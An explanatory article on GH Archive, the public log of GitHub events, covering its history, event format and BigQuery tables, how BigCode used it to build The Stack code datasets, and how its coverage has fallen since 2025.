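# GH Archive: the public GitHub event record and its use in building code datasets

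## What does GH Archive record?

GH Archive is a public log of activity on GitHub, a website where millions of programmers store, share and discuss code. Ilya Grigorik, then a web performance engineer at Google, started it in 2012 under the name GitHub Archive. Each entry records one action, such as uploading changes to a project or reporting a bug, along with the time, the person and the project. The log does not contain the projects' source code, but it is used to build code datasets because its entries identify projects by name. The Stack, a series of open datasets for training code-writing AI models, was built by taking project names from the log and then downloading the code separately.

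### Repositories, events and licences

GitHub stores a project in a repository, a folder of files together with the history of their changes. A repository's full name combines the owner's name and the project's, so apache/cassandra is the "cassandra" repository in the Apache Software Foundation's account. A programmer saves a set of changes as a commit and sends one or more commits to GitHub in a push. Other users can star a repository to bookmark it, fork it to get their own copy, or open an issue to report a problem. When someone does one of these things in public, GitHub creates an event, a short structured record of the action. Programs can read recent events through GitHub's API (application programming interface), a set of web addresses that return data instead of web pages.

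Dataset makers want to find as many repositories as they can because code models, the language models that write and complete programs, need a lot of training code. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models of different sizes on different amounts of code, then compared three larger training runs that used equal amounts of computation. The best of the three used about 150 tokens (fragments of text a few characters long) per model parameter, compared with the usual recommendation of 20 for ordinary prose. Its prediction error was about 1 per cent lower than that of the run at 20, and the result got worse again at 424. The researchers attribute this need for data to repetition, since so much code is alike that a model must be trained on a lot of it before it encounters anything new. Their training text came from public GitHub repositories.

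The right to reuse public code depends largely on its licence. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows reuse with few conditions, usually including credit to the author. A copyleft licence, such as the GPL, requires derivative works to carry the same terms, while weak copyleft licences, such as the LGPL and MPL, apply this requirement to only part of the work. If a repository has no licence, default copyright law applies and nobody else may copy, distribute or build on the code, as GitHub's *Licensing a repository* explains. GitHub's terms do let other users view and fork it, but this is not a general permission to use, modify or share the code, according to *No License*, a page in GitHub's licence guide. Exceptions in copyright law may still cover some uses.

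### How the archive began

Grigorik wanted to keep up with other people's work. *Analyzing Millions of GitHub Commits*, the slides for a talk Grigorik gave with Brian Doll of GitHub, describes the trouble of following more than 3,000 open-source projects. It also lists what Grigorik hoped to learn each day: which new projects were popular, in Ruby, in JavaScript and overall, and what the people Grigorik followed were following. This information could be found in the global timeline but not in a personal one. Nobody had a public archive of the global timeline, so Grigorik built a collector in a weekend.

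Some sources date the archive to 2011 and others to 2012 because its data begins on 12 February 2011, but the project started about thirteen months later. In an early slide, the data starts in March 2012. A later slide includes the announcement that the data "now goes back to Feb 12, 2011" and a thank-you to GitHub, which suggests that the company helped fill in the earlier months after the project had started. A copy of the metadata for the project's repository, *igrigorik/gharchive.org*, gives its creation date as 11 March 2012, and Netherland used a file from that day as the example in *GitHub Archive*, a launch notice on the Changelog site.

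Large ranges of raw files were awkward to analyse, and Grigorik soon loaded them into BigQuery, Google's cloud database service, where users can search them with SQL, the standard database query language. In *Using Google BigQuery to learn from GitHub data*, Grigorik (2012) reported over 120,000 public events a day, when GitHub had about 2.6 million public projects. GitHub announced the BigQuery copy in a post, *Data at GitHub*, the day BigQuery opened to the public in 2012.

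One of the first uses of GH Archive was a daily email. Its query, which Doll and Grigorik printed in their slides, selected repositories that were less than a day old, were not forks and had received at least five stars. This produced a list of repositories from event data ten years before the first version of The Stack.

### From a live feed to hourly files

Since 2015 GH Archive has drawn on the Events API, the GitHub interface that serves recent public events to programs. A program has to request new events repeatedly, which is called polling. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for events*, each request returns at most 100 events, and the feed is limited to the latest 300 events from the past 30 days. Each reply includes a tag that the program sends back with its next request. If there are no new events, GitHub returns "not modified" and does not count the request against the program's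 quota. The reply also gives the number of seconds the program must wait before its next request. GitHub warns that an event may take from 30 seconds to six hours to appear.

The 300-event limit is why an archive is needed. *GHTorrent*, a 2012 paper about a similar collecting project, lists the limit among the obstacles for researchers, along with a cap of 5,000 requests an hour. It also lists the lack of any call that returned whole collections of GitHub's main records, which meant a program had to go from one record to the next.

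GH Archive stores each hour's events in one compressed file of JSON, a text format that labels every value. For example, 2015-01-01-15.json.gz holds the hour from 3 p.m. on 1 January 2015. According to GH Archive, the hours are in Universal Time, but the slides from 2012 gave them in Pacific time, which could cause errors when matching early files to other records. Anyone can download the files without an account.

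The same events are loaded into BigQuery every hour, in daily, monthly and yearly tables. The choice between them is mostly about cost, because BigQuery charges for the data a query scans after the first terabyte each month. A query about one afternoon scans less data in a daily table than in a yearly one. Fields that all events share have their own columns. The payload, which differs by event type, is stored in a single column as a JSON string because GitHub may change its contents at any time. Another column, "other", holds new fields that don't have a column yet.

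*OpenGitHub*, a mirror of GH Archive on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face, has converted the early files into tables and counted what is in them:

| Year | Days with data | Events | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 (from 12 February) | 323 | 18,032,583 | 55,828 |
| 2012 | 366 | 42,537,517 | 116,222 |
| 2013 | 353 | 76,154,264 | 215,734 |
| 2014 | 348 | 124,581,314 | 357,992 |

The 2012 figure is close to the 120,000 a day that Grigorik reported that May, which is some evidence that the mirror's counts are accurate. The totals for 2013 and 2014 are slightly low because 12 days are missing from 2013 and 17 from 2014. Daily traffic still grew more than sixfold in three years. At the average rate in 2014, 300 events arrived in about 72 seconds, so a collector that stopped for two minutes would have missed some events.

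Pushes make up half of all events in the mirror, whose historical part runs to April 2015. Creating repositories, branches and tags accounts for another 12.6 per cent, stars for 9.2 per cent and comments on issues for 8.9 per cent. Bots make many of the pushes, and neither the archive nor the mirror filters them out.

### Inside one event

GitHub's documentation includes a sample push by octocat, the company's demonstration account. Its main fields are these:

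| Field | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| type | PushEvent | The kind of action |
| actor | octocat, user number 583231 | The account that acted |
| repo | octocat/Hello-World, repository number 1296269 | Where it happened |
| payload | Branch refs/heads/master; commit before the push 883efe03…; commit after it 7a8f3ac8… | Details specific to a push |
| created_at | 2022-06-07T07:50:26Z | The time, in UTC |

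Each event record also contains an identifier for the event, a flag that marks it as public and, where an organisation is involved, that organisation's name. The long strings in the payload are hashes that identify commits. A program can't reconstruct the changed files from these hashes, so it has to fetch the files from GitHub. Until a change in 2025, the payload of a push also listed the message and author of each commit, but not the code.

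Other payloads contain less, or much more. GitHub records a star as a WatchEvent, a name left over from when it called starring "watching", and the payload contains one word, "started". The payload of a PublicEvent, which marks a private repository becoming public, is empty. A comment on a proposed change includes the few lines of code under discussion, which is about as near as the log gets to source code. GitHub currently documents 16 types in *GitHub event types*, two fewer than Doll and Grigorik listed in 2012. None of them records the deletion of a repository. The DeleteEvent covers only branches and tags, so a repository named in the log may no longer exist.

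Events from before 2015 have a different format because GH Archive took them from GitHub's Timeline API, which GitHub has since retired. SentinelOne's *Exploring the GitHub Events Firehose* describes the timeline as an unofficial feed that ran alongside the Events API, each with some information the other lacked. Timeline events gave more context about the repository. For example, Grigorik's *sample PushEvent* (2012), which records a push to a Ruby project called spdy, includes the repository's description, its main programming language and its 10 forks and 206 watchers, as well as the commit message and the author's email address. The newer format gives only the repository's ID number, name and link. Old events about issues, however, have only an identifying number where newer ones have the issue's title and text.

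For someone who wants a list of repositories, the loss of the snapshot matters more. A program could once read a project's language straight from a push event, and since 2015 it has to look that up elsewhere. The licence is not among the shared fields either. What every event does still have is the name, and one short query is enough to collect the names for a month. This one follows the table and column names in *gharchive bigquery examples*, a set of worked queries:

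```sql
SELECT DISTINCT repo.name
FROM `githubarchive.month.202402`
```

The result has one row for each repository name that appeared in a public event in February 2024, so it omits repositories with no public events that month. Adding `WHERE type = 'PushEvent'` would narrow it to repositories that received new commits. A repository renamed during the month can appear twice, under its old and new names.

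### The other GitHub dataset on BigQuery

BigQuery hosts a second public collection of GitHub data, bigquery-public-data.github_repos, which does contain source code. Google and GitHub released it in June 2016. GitHub's *Making open source data more available* gives its size as 2.8 million repositories, 145 million commits, over 2 billion file paths and the latest contents of 163 million files. In Google's announcement, *GitHub on BigQuery*, Hoffa (2016) promised the source code of "almost 2 billion files", which seems to count paths rather than distinct files. Many paths can lead to identical contents, and the contents table excludes binary files and anything of 1 MB or more.

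Arfon Smith, who ran GitHub's open data programme, explained how the two collections are related in *GitHub and Google on Public Datasets & Google BigQuery*, a Changelog podcast interview from the same year. Someone who found a push in GH Archive had to use GitHub's API to see what had changed. The new tables supplied the files and commits that the events describe, but only for projects with an open-source licence, on the reasoning that such a licence lets third parties take a copy. GH Archive lists any repository with public activity, whatever its licence, and has kept adding new ones.

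GH Archive and the 2016 GitHub code dataset are easy to confuse, partly because GitHub's own announcement presented the new tables as an expansion of GH Archive's data. *OctoPack* (2023), which built a large collection of commits for training code models, names its source as "the GitHub archive available on GCP" (Google's cloud platform), but the size it gives is that of the 2016 code dataset. The table names are the safest way to tell the two apart, since a query on "githubarchive" searches events and a query on "github_repos" searches code and commits.

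The second collection was an early source of training data for code models. CodeGen, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, was trained partly on a multilingual subset of it, according to *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models* (2024). Researchers still use it. *Themis* (2026) prints a query that joins the collection's tables of commits, languages and licences and keeps only commits under one of twelve named licences, including MIT, Apache 2.0 and the AGPL, a copyleft licence. The same selection takes more steps with GH Archive. For *JavaBERT* (2021), a model of the Java language, the researchers used the event files to list active projects, then had to query GitHub's API for each project's language and licence before choosing which to keep.

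## How did The Stack turn an event log into a code dataset?

BigCode, an open research collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, released the first version of The Stack in 2022. Its members used GH Archive to find as many GitHub repositories as possible.

### From names to files

For *The Stack*, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) started with the events from 1 January 2015 to 31 March 2022. They gave no reason for the first date, but the archive's format changed then, so a single method could read all the events. They needed only the repository's name from each event, and removing duplicates left 220.92 million names.

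Next they tried to clone (copy) every repository on the list from GitHub. This took a cluster of computers a couple of months, and the downloads date from between November 2021 and June 2022. Cloning worked for 137.36 million names, or 62 per cent. Some of the other repositories no longer existed, and owners had made others private.

The Stack contains code as it stood when the repository was downloaded, regardless of when its events were logged. For example, a repository that last appeared in the log in 2016 entered the dataset in its 2021 or 2022 state.

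The downloaded repositories contained 51.76 billion files, but only 5.28 billion were unique. Programmers often copy whole projects. Git, the version-control program that GitHub is built on, computes a hash from each file's contents, and identical files have identical hashes. The researchers compared these hashes so they could store each unique file only once. They left out binary files, such as images, and most files larger than 1 MB. The stored files took up 92.36 TB uncompressed.

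### Why names, repositories and downloads differ

An invented example with five events shows why 220.92 million names are not 220.92 million projects:

| Event | Name in the event | Repository number | State when the crawler arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | ana/maps | 101 | Renamed ana/atlas |
| Star | ana/maps | 101 | Renamed ana/atlas |
| Push | ana/atlas | 101 | Public |
| New issue | ben/notes | 102 | Deleted |
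| Push | cho/diary | 103 | Private |

The five events give a list of four repository names, because ana/maps appears twice. These names belong to three repositories, because the owner of ana/maps renamed it ana/atlas. The crawler fails on ben/notes and cho/diary. It downloads both ana/maps and ana/atlas, but the two downloads contain the same project, because GitHub redirects requests for a renamed repository to its new address.

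The 62 per cent is therefore a share of names, not the share of projects that survived. The 137.36 million downloads may also include some projects twice. This does little harm to the dataset, because the second copy's files have the same hashes as the first's and take up no extra space. It is worse when an owner renames a repository and then creates a new one under the old name, because the redirect stops working and the old name leads to a different project.

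A repository's ID number doesn't change when the repository is renamed, so counting IDs instead of names would avoid counting renamed repositories twice. The third version of The Stack gives both the ID and the name of every repository.

### What the filters removed

Kocetkov and colleagues reported detailed sizes for 30 popular programming languages. Files in these languages came to 29.6 TB. Keeping only those with a permissive licence left 3.1 TB, and near-deduplication, which removes files that are almost identical to others, left 1.45 TB. Some languages lost much more than others:

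| Language | Any licence (GB) | Permissive licence (GB) | After near-deduplication (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 9,491 | 746 | 279 |
| JavaScript | 5,820 | 486 | 221 |
| TypeScript | 4,145 | 131 | 120 |
| Java | 1,312 | 271 | 119 |
| Python | 738 | 191 | 80 |
| Rust | 79 | 40 | 14 |
| All 30 languages | 29,648 | 3,136 | 1,451 |

About half of the Rust code had a permissive licence, compared with a quarter of the Python and 3 per cent of the TypeScript. Training a model on the filtered files therefore exposes it to a different mix of languages from the one on GitHub.

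Exact deduplication misses a copied file in which someone has changed a single line, because the change gives it a new hash. For near-deduplication, the researchers split each file into words and measured the overlap between files by their Jaccard similarity, the number of different words that two files share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

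The Stack treated two files as near-duplicates if the number of different words they shared, divided by the number of different words across both files, was above 0.85. If two files have 100 different words each and share 92 of them, they have 108 different words in total. The result is 92/108, or 0.852, so one of the files can be removed. If they shared 91, the result would be 0.835 and both would stay.

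Comparing every pair among 317 million files would take about 50 quadrillion comparisons. The researchers avoided this with MinHash, which reduces each file to a short signature. A hash function assigns a number to every word, and the signature records the lowest number in the file. Each distinct word across two files is equally likely to have the lowest number, and the files' lowest numbers match only if both files contain that lowest-numbered word. The chance of a match therefore equals the files' Jaccard similarity. A single match is weak evidence of similarity, so the researchers repeated this with 256 different numberings. They then used locality-sensitive hashing to group files with similar signatures, and looked for duplicates only within the groups.

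Near-deduplication removed 38.6 per cent of the permissively licensed files and 53.7 per cent of their volume. To test whether this helped, the researchers trained small models (350 million parameters) on different versions of the Python files. They tested the models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts passed its tests. Near-deduplication raised the score from 27.2 to 37.0 per cent, even though it left less than half as much code to train on. The licence filter lowered the score, since a model trained on near-deduplicated Python under any licence scored 44.0 per cent.

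Few of the names on the original list led to code in the finished dataset. Release 1.2 of The Stack contains files from 18.7 million repositories owned by 6.4 million accounts, according to *OctoPack*. That works out to about one repository for every twelve names, although the release covers more languages than the 30 in the table.

### Finding repositories without a search

The obvious way to find repositories is to search GitHub for them, but its search interface returns at most 1,000 results per query. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, a large collection of text for training language models, had to work around this limit. They wanted every repository with more than 100 stars, a number they used as a sign of quality, and divided the search into many small ones by repository size. Their first query covered sizes from 0 to 5 bytes and returned 965 results. For the next one,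 they estimated how wide a range would return about 1,000:

$$\text{new upper bound} = \text{lower bound} + \frac{1000}{n/r}$$

Here *n* is the number of results from the previous query and *r* is the width of its range. With 965 results over 5 bytes, there are 193 per byte, so the next range should be about 5 bytes wide. If a query still returned too many results, the program made a new estimate and tried again.

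Anyone with the event log's files can list every repository named in them. A repository with no stars is as easy to find as a famous one, as long as it has had at least one public event. *World of Code* (2020), which describes a research collection of open-source code, counted about 126.6 million projects in GH Archive's tables for 2011 to 2019.

Without a minimum number of stars, a dataset includes a lot of beginners' work. The sample rows on the page for The Stack's third version include a navigation bar made for practice and a small site for a music survey, neither of which has a star. The Pile's rule would have excluded both. Whether excluding them would be a loss depends on what the model is for, but a dataset maker can remove unpopular repositories from the list later and can't select ones that were never on it.

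*Public Git Archive* (2018) also applied the star rule to event data. It took the most-starred repositories from GHTorrent, a similar project that also collected GitHub's events. Its list had 187,352 addresses, and the finished dataset has 182,014 projects, or 97 per cent. The Stack's share was lower, at 62 per cent, but its list went back seven years and included repositories that may have mattered only to their owners.

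The best evidence that the longer list was worth compiling is a comparison with CodeParrot, a dataset drawn from the 2016 collection of GitHub code on BigQuery. In the same 30 languages, The Stack has 3,136 GB of code and CodeParrot has 873 GB, even though only CodeParrot includes copyleft code. Kocetkov and colleagues also trained a model on each dataset's near-deduplicated Python. The model trained on The Stack solved 37.0 per cent of the HumanEval problems, and the one trained on CodeParrot solved 30.4 per cent. The researchers later found that 292 of The Stack's Python files contained text from the test problems, while none of CodeParrot's did. When they removed those files and retrained the model, its score fell only to 36.0 per cent. The Stack's code was also newer, however, so the longer list may not explain the whole difference.

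Researchers can also use the log to find repositories on a single subject. For *LS-CAT*, Bjertnes, Tørring and Elster (2021) wanted programs written in CUDA, Nvidia's language for running general computations on graphics chips. They searched GH Archive on BigQuery for the word "CUDA" and found 18,534 repositories. They downloaded each as a zip file, which was about twice as fast as cloning, and obtained 16,247 of them, or 88 per cent. Like BigCode, they attributed the failed downloads to repositories that owners had removed or made private.

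The researchers needed programs they could run and time, but of 100 repositories picked at random, only three compiled without changes. So they extracted individual functions and generated a small program around each one, which gave them 19,683 working functions and about 5 million timings. Their keyword search would have missed any CUDA project whose events never used the word, a risk that BigCode avoided by collecting every repository name.

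### The second version: code from another archive

For The Stack v2, BigCode stopped downloading code from GitHub and took it from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive that had already copied it (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024, *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*). Software Heritage also collects code from other sources, including GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, and PyPI, the main library of Python packages. It publishes a graph that links files to folders, folders to commits and commits to repositories, with each identical item stored once. The researchers extracted the latest copy of every GitHub repository from the September 2023 edition.

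GH Archive no longer supplied the repository list, but the researchers used its metadata to fill in missing details about repositories. A repository can have many branches, or parallel versions, and the researchers wanted only the main one. They chose the branch that the metadata listed as the default, or one named "main" or "master". The metadata also included a licence for about 3 per cent of repositories, and the researchers scanned the files of the rest to find theirs.

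The archive's larger contribution was the text of issues and their comments. When someone opens an issue or comments on one, the event's payload includes what they wrote, so a researcher can rebuild the whole conversation by collecting the issue's events in order, without requesting data from GitHub. BigCode had also done this for its first models, according to a case study in The Turing Way, a data science handbook. It released those issues as a separate dataset.

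Lozhkov and colleagues dropped issues with fewer than 200 characters of text and cut the middle out of very long comments. Together, these steps removed 17 per cent of the volume. They also removed comments by bots, which they identified from words in the usernames. They then kept only issues with two or more participants and some shorter ones by a single person, which removed 38 per cent of the remaining issues. Finally, they replaced usernames with numbers.

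Pull requests, in which a programmer proposes a change to a project and others review it, required both archives. The discussion came from five types of event in GH Archive. These events also gave the hashes of the commits before and after the change, which the researchers used to fetch the files from Software Heritage. They then compared the two sets of files to work out what the programmer had proposed to change. If Software Heritage lacked the files, they had to discard the pull request.

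This produced about 300 million pull requests with 15 TB of code. The researchers discarded those opened by bots, those that nobody had approved or merged, and those with very short titles or descriptions. They also took only a sample from each repository so that a few busy projects would not dominate. About 3.3 million pull requests, totalling 67.3 GB, remained for training.

### The third version: back to GitHub

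For The Stack v3, which it released in 2026, Hugging Face went back to downloading code from GitHub. Its repository list combined every repository that appeared in GH Archive with every GitHub repository known to Software Heritage in May 2025.

The v3 crawler visited each repository's page and downloaded one snapshot of its default branch, without the history. It skipped forks with fewer than five stars but set no minimum for other repositories. The crawl finished on 7 August 2025 with 224 million repositories and 113.7 TB of code. Hugging Face then removed near-duplicates and low-quality files to make the training set, which has 15.9 TB of code, or about 4.9 trillion tokens, from 173 million repositories. The training set includes no issues or pull requests, so GH Archive supplied only repository names for v3, as it had for the code in v1.

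The full corpus of Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* lists 43.9 billion files but omits the contents of 28.3 billion, according to the dataset's page. Some of those 28.3 billion are binary or larger than 5 MB, and others are in no language the software recognised. Each file's entry still gives its path, and the repository's entry gives its name and commit, so anyone who wants these files, such as the PDFs, can go back to GitHub for them.

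| | v1 | v2 | v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest code | 2022 | 2023 | August 2025 |
| Repository list | GH Archive | Software Heritage | GH Archive and Software Heritage |
| Source of the code | GitHub | Software Heritage | GitHub |
| Text from GH Archive | Issues, as a separate dataset | Issues and pull requests | None |
| Full dataset | 6.4 TB | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB |
| Training set, code only | About 200 billion tokens | About 550 billion tokens | About 4.9 trillion tokens |
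| Languages | 358 | 618 | 713 |

The sizes come from Hugging Face, and the 6.4 TB for v1 refers to a later release with more languages than the first. These sizes make the growth from v1 to v2 look larger than it was, because the v1 figure counts only permissively licensed code, while v2 and v3 also include unlicensed code. Before filtering by licence, BigCode had stored 92.36 TB for v1, more than the whole of v2.

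Token counts for v2 can also mislead. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember* (2025) gives its size as 67.5 TB and around 900 billion tokens, but these figures describe different datasets. Together they would imply about 75 bytes per token, compared with about three in the v3 training set. The 67.5 TB is the unfiltered code. The 900 billion tokens are the training set for StarCoder2, BigCode's second family of code models, and include issues, pull requests, documentation and other text as well as code.

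From v2 to v3, the full dataset grew by a factor of 1.7 and the training set by a factor of about nine, so most of the new training data must come from keeping a larger share of the code. One reason is that a bug in v2's near-deduplication threw away more files than intended. The team found the bug while building v3, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Fresh Data for Coding Models*.

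## How complete is the record, and what has it lost since 2025?

GH Archive probably recorded most public events until 2025. Since then it has missed a large share of them, and GitHub has removed details from the event data. Both losses harm activity counts more than they harm a list of repositories.

### Gaps in the polling

The archive is missing some hours entirely. A check with *gha*, go-faster's set of tools for processing the archive, found that 319 of 68,952 hourly files were missing, or about 0.5 per cent.

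A missing event is harder to notice than a missing file, because nothing in the file marks the gap. In *Missing events*, issue 294 in GH Archive's repository, lukaszgryglicki (2023) described a case that came up in DevStats, a set of dashboards on open-source contributions. The archive had the comments and reviews on a pull request opened in October 2023, but no event for its opening. It was also missing an issue and five comments by the same person. Another user added a case that matters more for repository lists, in which a repository was missing from the file for 3 p.m. on 29 February 2024.

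In May 2024 a contributor called bored-engineer explained the gaps in the same thread. The feed's 300 events come in three pages of 100, and GH Archive's recorder read only the first. GitHub seems to replace all three pages at once, so an event can appear on page two or three and vanish without reaching page one. If 250 events arrive between two updates, the recorder gets 100 and loses 150. According to bored-engineer, seconds with more than 100 events were fairly common.

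The proposed fix was to request all three pages every second and use the event IDs to discard repeats. That comes to 10,800 requests an hour, but GitHub allows only 5,000 per access token. bored-engineer suggested using an app on a paid enterprise account, which has a limit of 15,000, or giving each page its own token. Even then, polling every second might break the rules, since the sample reply in GitHub's documentation sets a 60-second wait between polls.

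There is no public sign that GH Archive adopted the fix. Grigorik welcomed an offer of help early in the thread, but nobody linked a code change to the issue. As of December 2025, the latest push to the project's repository was on 25 May 2025, according to *igrigorik/gharchive.org*, and it is unclear what that push changed. GH Archive's website has no warning about missing events.

Anyone who knows which repository a gap affects can request up to 300 of that repository's events from GitHub, but only those from the last 30 days. GitHub shortened this period from 90 days in January 2025, as it announced in *Upcoming changes to data retention for Events API* (2024).

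### What GitHub removed in October 2025

On 7 October 2025 GitHub shortened the payloads of several event types. Push events lost their list of commits and their commit count. *Breaking OSCI*, by ihrigb, shows a push event from before the change that includes the commit message and the author's name and email address, and one from after it that has none of these. The change broke OSCI, an index of open-source contributions that relied on the email addresses.

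Pull request events lost the fields that GitHub found slow to generate. GitHub also removed a field giving the author's relationship to the project, such as member or first-time contributor, from seven event types.

GitHub removed these fields to deliver events faster. Some of them needed resource-intensive database calls, and events could take up to eight hours to appear. GitHub said events with shorter payloads would be available "almost immediately", although its documentation still warns of delays of up to six hours. It also said there was "no loss of data", because programs could still get the removed fields through the REST API, GitHub's general interface for requesting individual records.

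A push event still contains two commit hashes, and a program can ask GitHub to compare them and return the commits in between. This works for someone following one project, but it is much less practical for the whole site. One request used to return up to 100 events with their details. If half of those are pushes, as in the archive's early years, the program now needs about 50 more requests to get the same details, and one token's hourly request limit covers only 5,000 pushes. The details may also be gone by then if the owner has deleted the repository or made it private.

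Even companies that needed only their own customers' data had trouble. Harness' *GitHub Commit Ingestion Breaking Change* reports that the company's software for measuring programmers' work stopped receiving commits made outside pull requests, about 3 per cent of the total. Harness later recovered three months of these commits, but only for customers whose access tokens still worked.

Some researchers have stopped their data at the change. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026), a study of programmers' careers, ends in September 2025 on the grounds that later commit-level data "cannot be rebuilt from any public source". That claim is slightly too strong, since anyone can clone a public repository and read the authors' names in its history, but doing so for every repository would take a months-long crawl like the one for The Stack v1.

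The change did not affect the method used to build the repository lists for v1 and v3, because every event still includes the repository's name. Repeating v2's collection of pull requests would be harder, because the archive lacks pull request descriptions after 9 October 2025.

### How much the archive still catches

GH Archive also captured 14 per cent fewer events in 2025 than in 2024, even though GitHub kept growing, according to *how much should you trust your oss data* (Vargas and Nesbitt, 2026). Sophia Vargas works in Google's open-source office, and Andrew Nesbitt runs Ecosyste.ms, which collects data on open-source packages. They estimate that the archive has captured about half of all events since 2025, and perhaps only 20 per cent of some types in 2026. They advise against using it for any measure of volume.

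A direct comparison gave a much lower figure. For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched the GitHub API hour by hour and collected every public issue and pull request created from 1 June to 30 September 2026, a total of 95,075,061 items. GH Archive held roughly 2 per cent of the August issues in their crawl.

This is better evidence than an estimate because the crawl provides a full count for comparison, but it covers only one kind of event in one month. The archive may have lost more issues than other events, or its coverage may have worsened during the year. Either would help explain the difference between 2 per cent and Vargas and Nesbitt's 20 per cent.

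The issues that survived seem representative in at least one respect. Nakibly and Babo searched for hidden text addressed to AI programs and found it in nearly the same share of issues in both sources. They therefore use the archive's rates as estimates and its counts as minimums.

The cause of the fall is unknown, and neither Grigorik nor GitHub appears to have explained it publicly. Vargas and Nesbitt suspect that the API's limits are too low for the growth in repositories and automated tools. GitHub's own figures make this plausible. Willison (2026) quotes Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, as saying that there were 1 billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by April 2026. The rate rose from about 32 commits a second to about 455, while the feed still shows 300 events at a time. But one push can carry many commits, and the figures may include private repositories, so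 they aren't a measure of how many events the recorder should have seen.

The archive's losses began in 2025, so GitHub's 2026 restrictions on star data do not explain them. The restrictions also applied to a different interface, which lists who starred a repository and when. On 30 June 2026 GitHub announced that only a repository's administrators and collaborators would be able to see this list. *GitHub Has Restricted Access to Star Data* (Tianzhou, 2026) explained that this broke the charts on Star History, a website that shows how projects gain stars. GitHub made the change to protect users' privacy, according to its *New API endpoint provides privacy-safe star history data* (2026), which announced a replacement that September. The replacement gives star counts over time without naming anyone, so a dataset maker can still use stars to choose repositories.

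### Why a repository list loses less

To count a project's activity, a researcher needs every event. If the archive records 2 per cent of them, a project with 1,000 new issues appears to have about 20. Multiplying by 50 would correct this only if the share stayed the same from month to month and across event types. It evidently doesn't, so a chart of activity could show a decline while the project was growing.

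A repository list needs only one event from each repository. If the archive catches each event independently with probability *p*, it misses all *k* events from a repository with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that the repository gets onto the list is therefore:

$$P(\text{listed}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

| Public events in the repository | 2% of events caught | 20% caught | 50% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
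| 1 | 2% | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 6% | 49% | 88% |
| 10 | 18% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 87% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of what is missing. The 2 per cent comes from issues alone, and nobody has published a similar comparison for pushes or repository creation. The losses may also not be independent. If a student creates a repository and pushes to it ten times in the same hour, one missing hourly file removes all of those events, whereas if the events were spread over a year, some would be more likely to remain in the record.

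The losses clearly bias the list of repositories towards busy projects. Even with heavy losses, a busy project will almost certainly be on the list, while a repository with a few pushes and no visitors will probably be missing. If the archive records 2 per cent of events, a repository needs 35 events for an even chance of being listed. The missing repositories would include much of the beginners' and personal code on GitHub.

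The losses are also limited to newer projects. A repository that GH Archive recorded in 2019 stays on the list of repositories no matter how few events the archive captures now. The Stack v3 was less exposed to these losses than a dataset begun today would be, because its crawl finished in August 2025 and its repository list also drew on Software Heritage.

### Checking another archive against old pushes

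Researchers can also use the older record to find what other collections lack. In *Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away*, Mockus (2026) gathered 1.118 billion commit hashes from its push events and looked for each one in World of Code, a research collection of open-source code.

A commit can be absent because the collection never copied it, or because its owner removed it first. Programmers can use a force-push to replace commits already on GitHub. GH Archive has no field that identifies force-pushes, so Mockus looked for breaks in the sequence of pushes. Suppose one push moves a branch from commit A to commit B. If the next push starts from A again and ends at C, someone has discarded B.

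| Result | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Present in World of Code | 596 million | 53.35% |
| Absent, and rewritten by a force-push | 72 million | 6.47% |
| Absent, with no sign of a force-push | 449 million | 40.18% |

Mockus labels the last group "never-ingested" but treats 40.18 per cent as an upper bound on what World of Code failed to collect. Some of these commits were too recent for the edition tested, or belonged to repositories that World of Code had not revisited. Others disappeared when an owner deleted a repository or made it private, which leaves no break in the sequence. Events before 2015 lack the earlier hash, so the method can't find force-pushes from that period. Mockus also searched a table of processed commits that is less complete than World of Code's raw data.

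Rewriting accounts for about one in seven of the missing commits. The paper's figure of one in fifteen is the rewritten share of all the commits, including those that were present.

Gaps in GH Archive can also cause errors in this test. If the log has a push from A to B and another from C to D but lacks the one from B to C, it looks as if someone discarded B. To check the effect of longer outages, Mockus excluded the 440,594 apparent force-pushes, out of 167 million, that spanned an outage. This reduced rewritten commits as a share of present and rewritten commits combined only from 10.82 to 10.76 per cent. The check doesn't cover single events lost in busy seconds. Such losses became much more common in 2025 if Vargas and Nesbitt are right, so the rewritten share may be too high for recent pushes.

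The results by repository are more useful for compiling a list. Mockus found pushes to 78 million repositories, and World of Code had none of the pushed commits for about 46 million of them. Some of those repositories no longer exist, but the log still lists their names, so a crawler can try to download them.

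## Do licence filters and opt-outs respect developers' wishes?

Licence filters and opt-outs respect developers' wishes only in part. The first version of The Stack kept only code under licences that the dataset's makers had classed as permissive, but the second and third versions also include code with no licence. Developers can have their repositories removed from future releases, but not from copies already downloaded.

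GH Archive records public activity in a repository regardless of what its owner thinks about reuse. According to GH Archive's notice, its data may be subject to third-party rights. Anyone who builds a dataset from the log therefore has to work out separately what each owner allows.

### How v1 looked for licences

For v1, Kocetkov and colleagues took licences from GH Archive where they could, presumably from the payloads of certain events. A licence was available only if the owner had set one through GitHub's website, as the owners of 26.4 million (19 per cent) of the 137.36 million downloaded repositories had. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack* gives about 12 per cent, which seems to be the share of all the repository names on the original list.

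For the other 110.9 million repositories, the researchers ran go-license-detector, a program that compares a repository's files with known licences. It listed possible licences, each with a confidence score and the file it came from. The researchers took the highest-scoring match for each file and counted the repository as permissively licensed only if all those matches were permissive licences.

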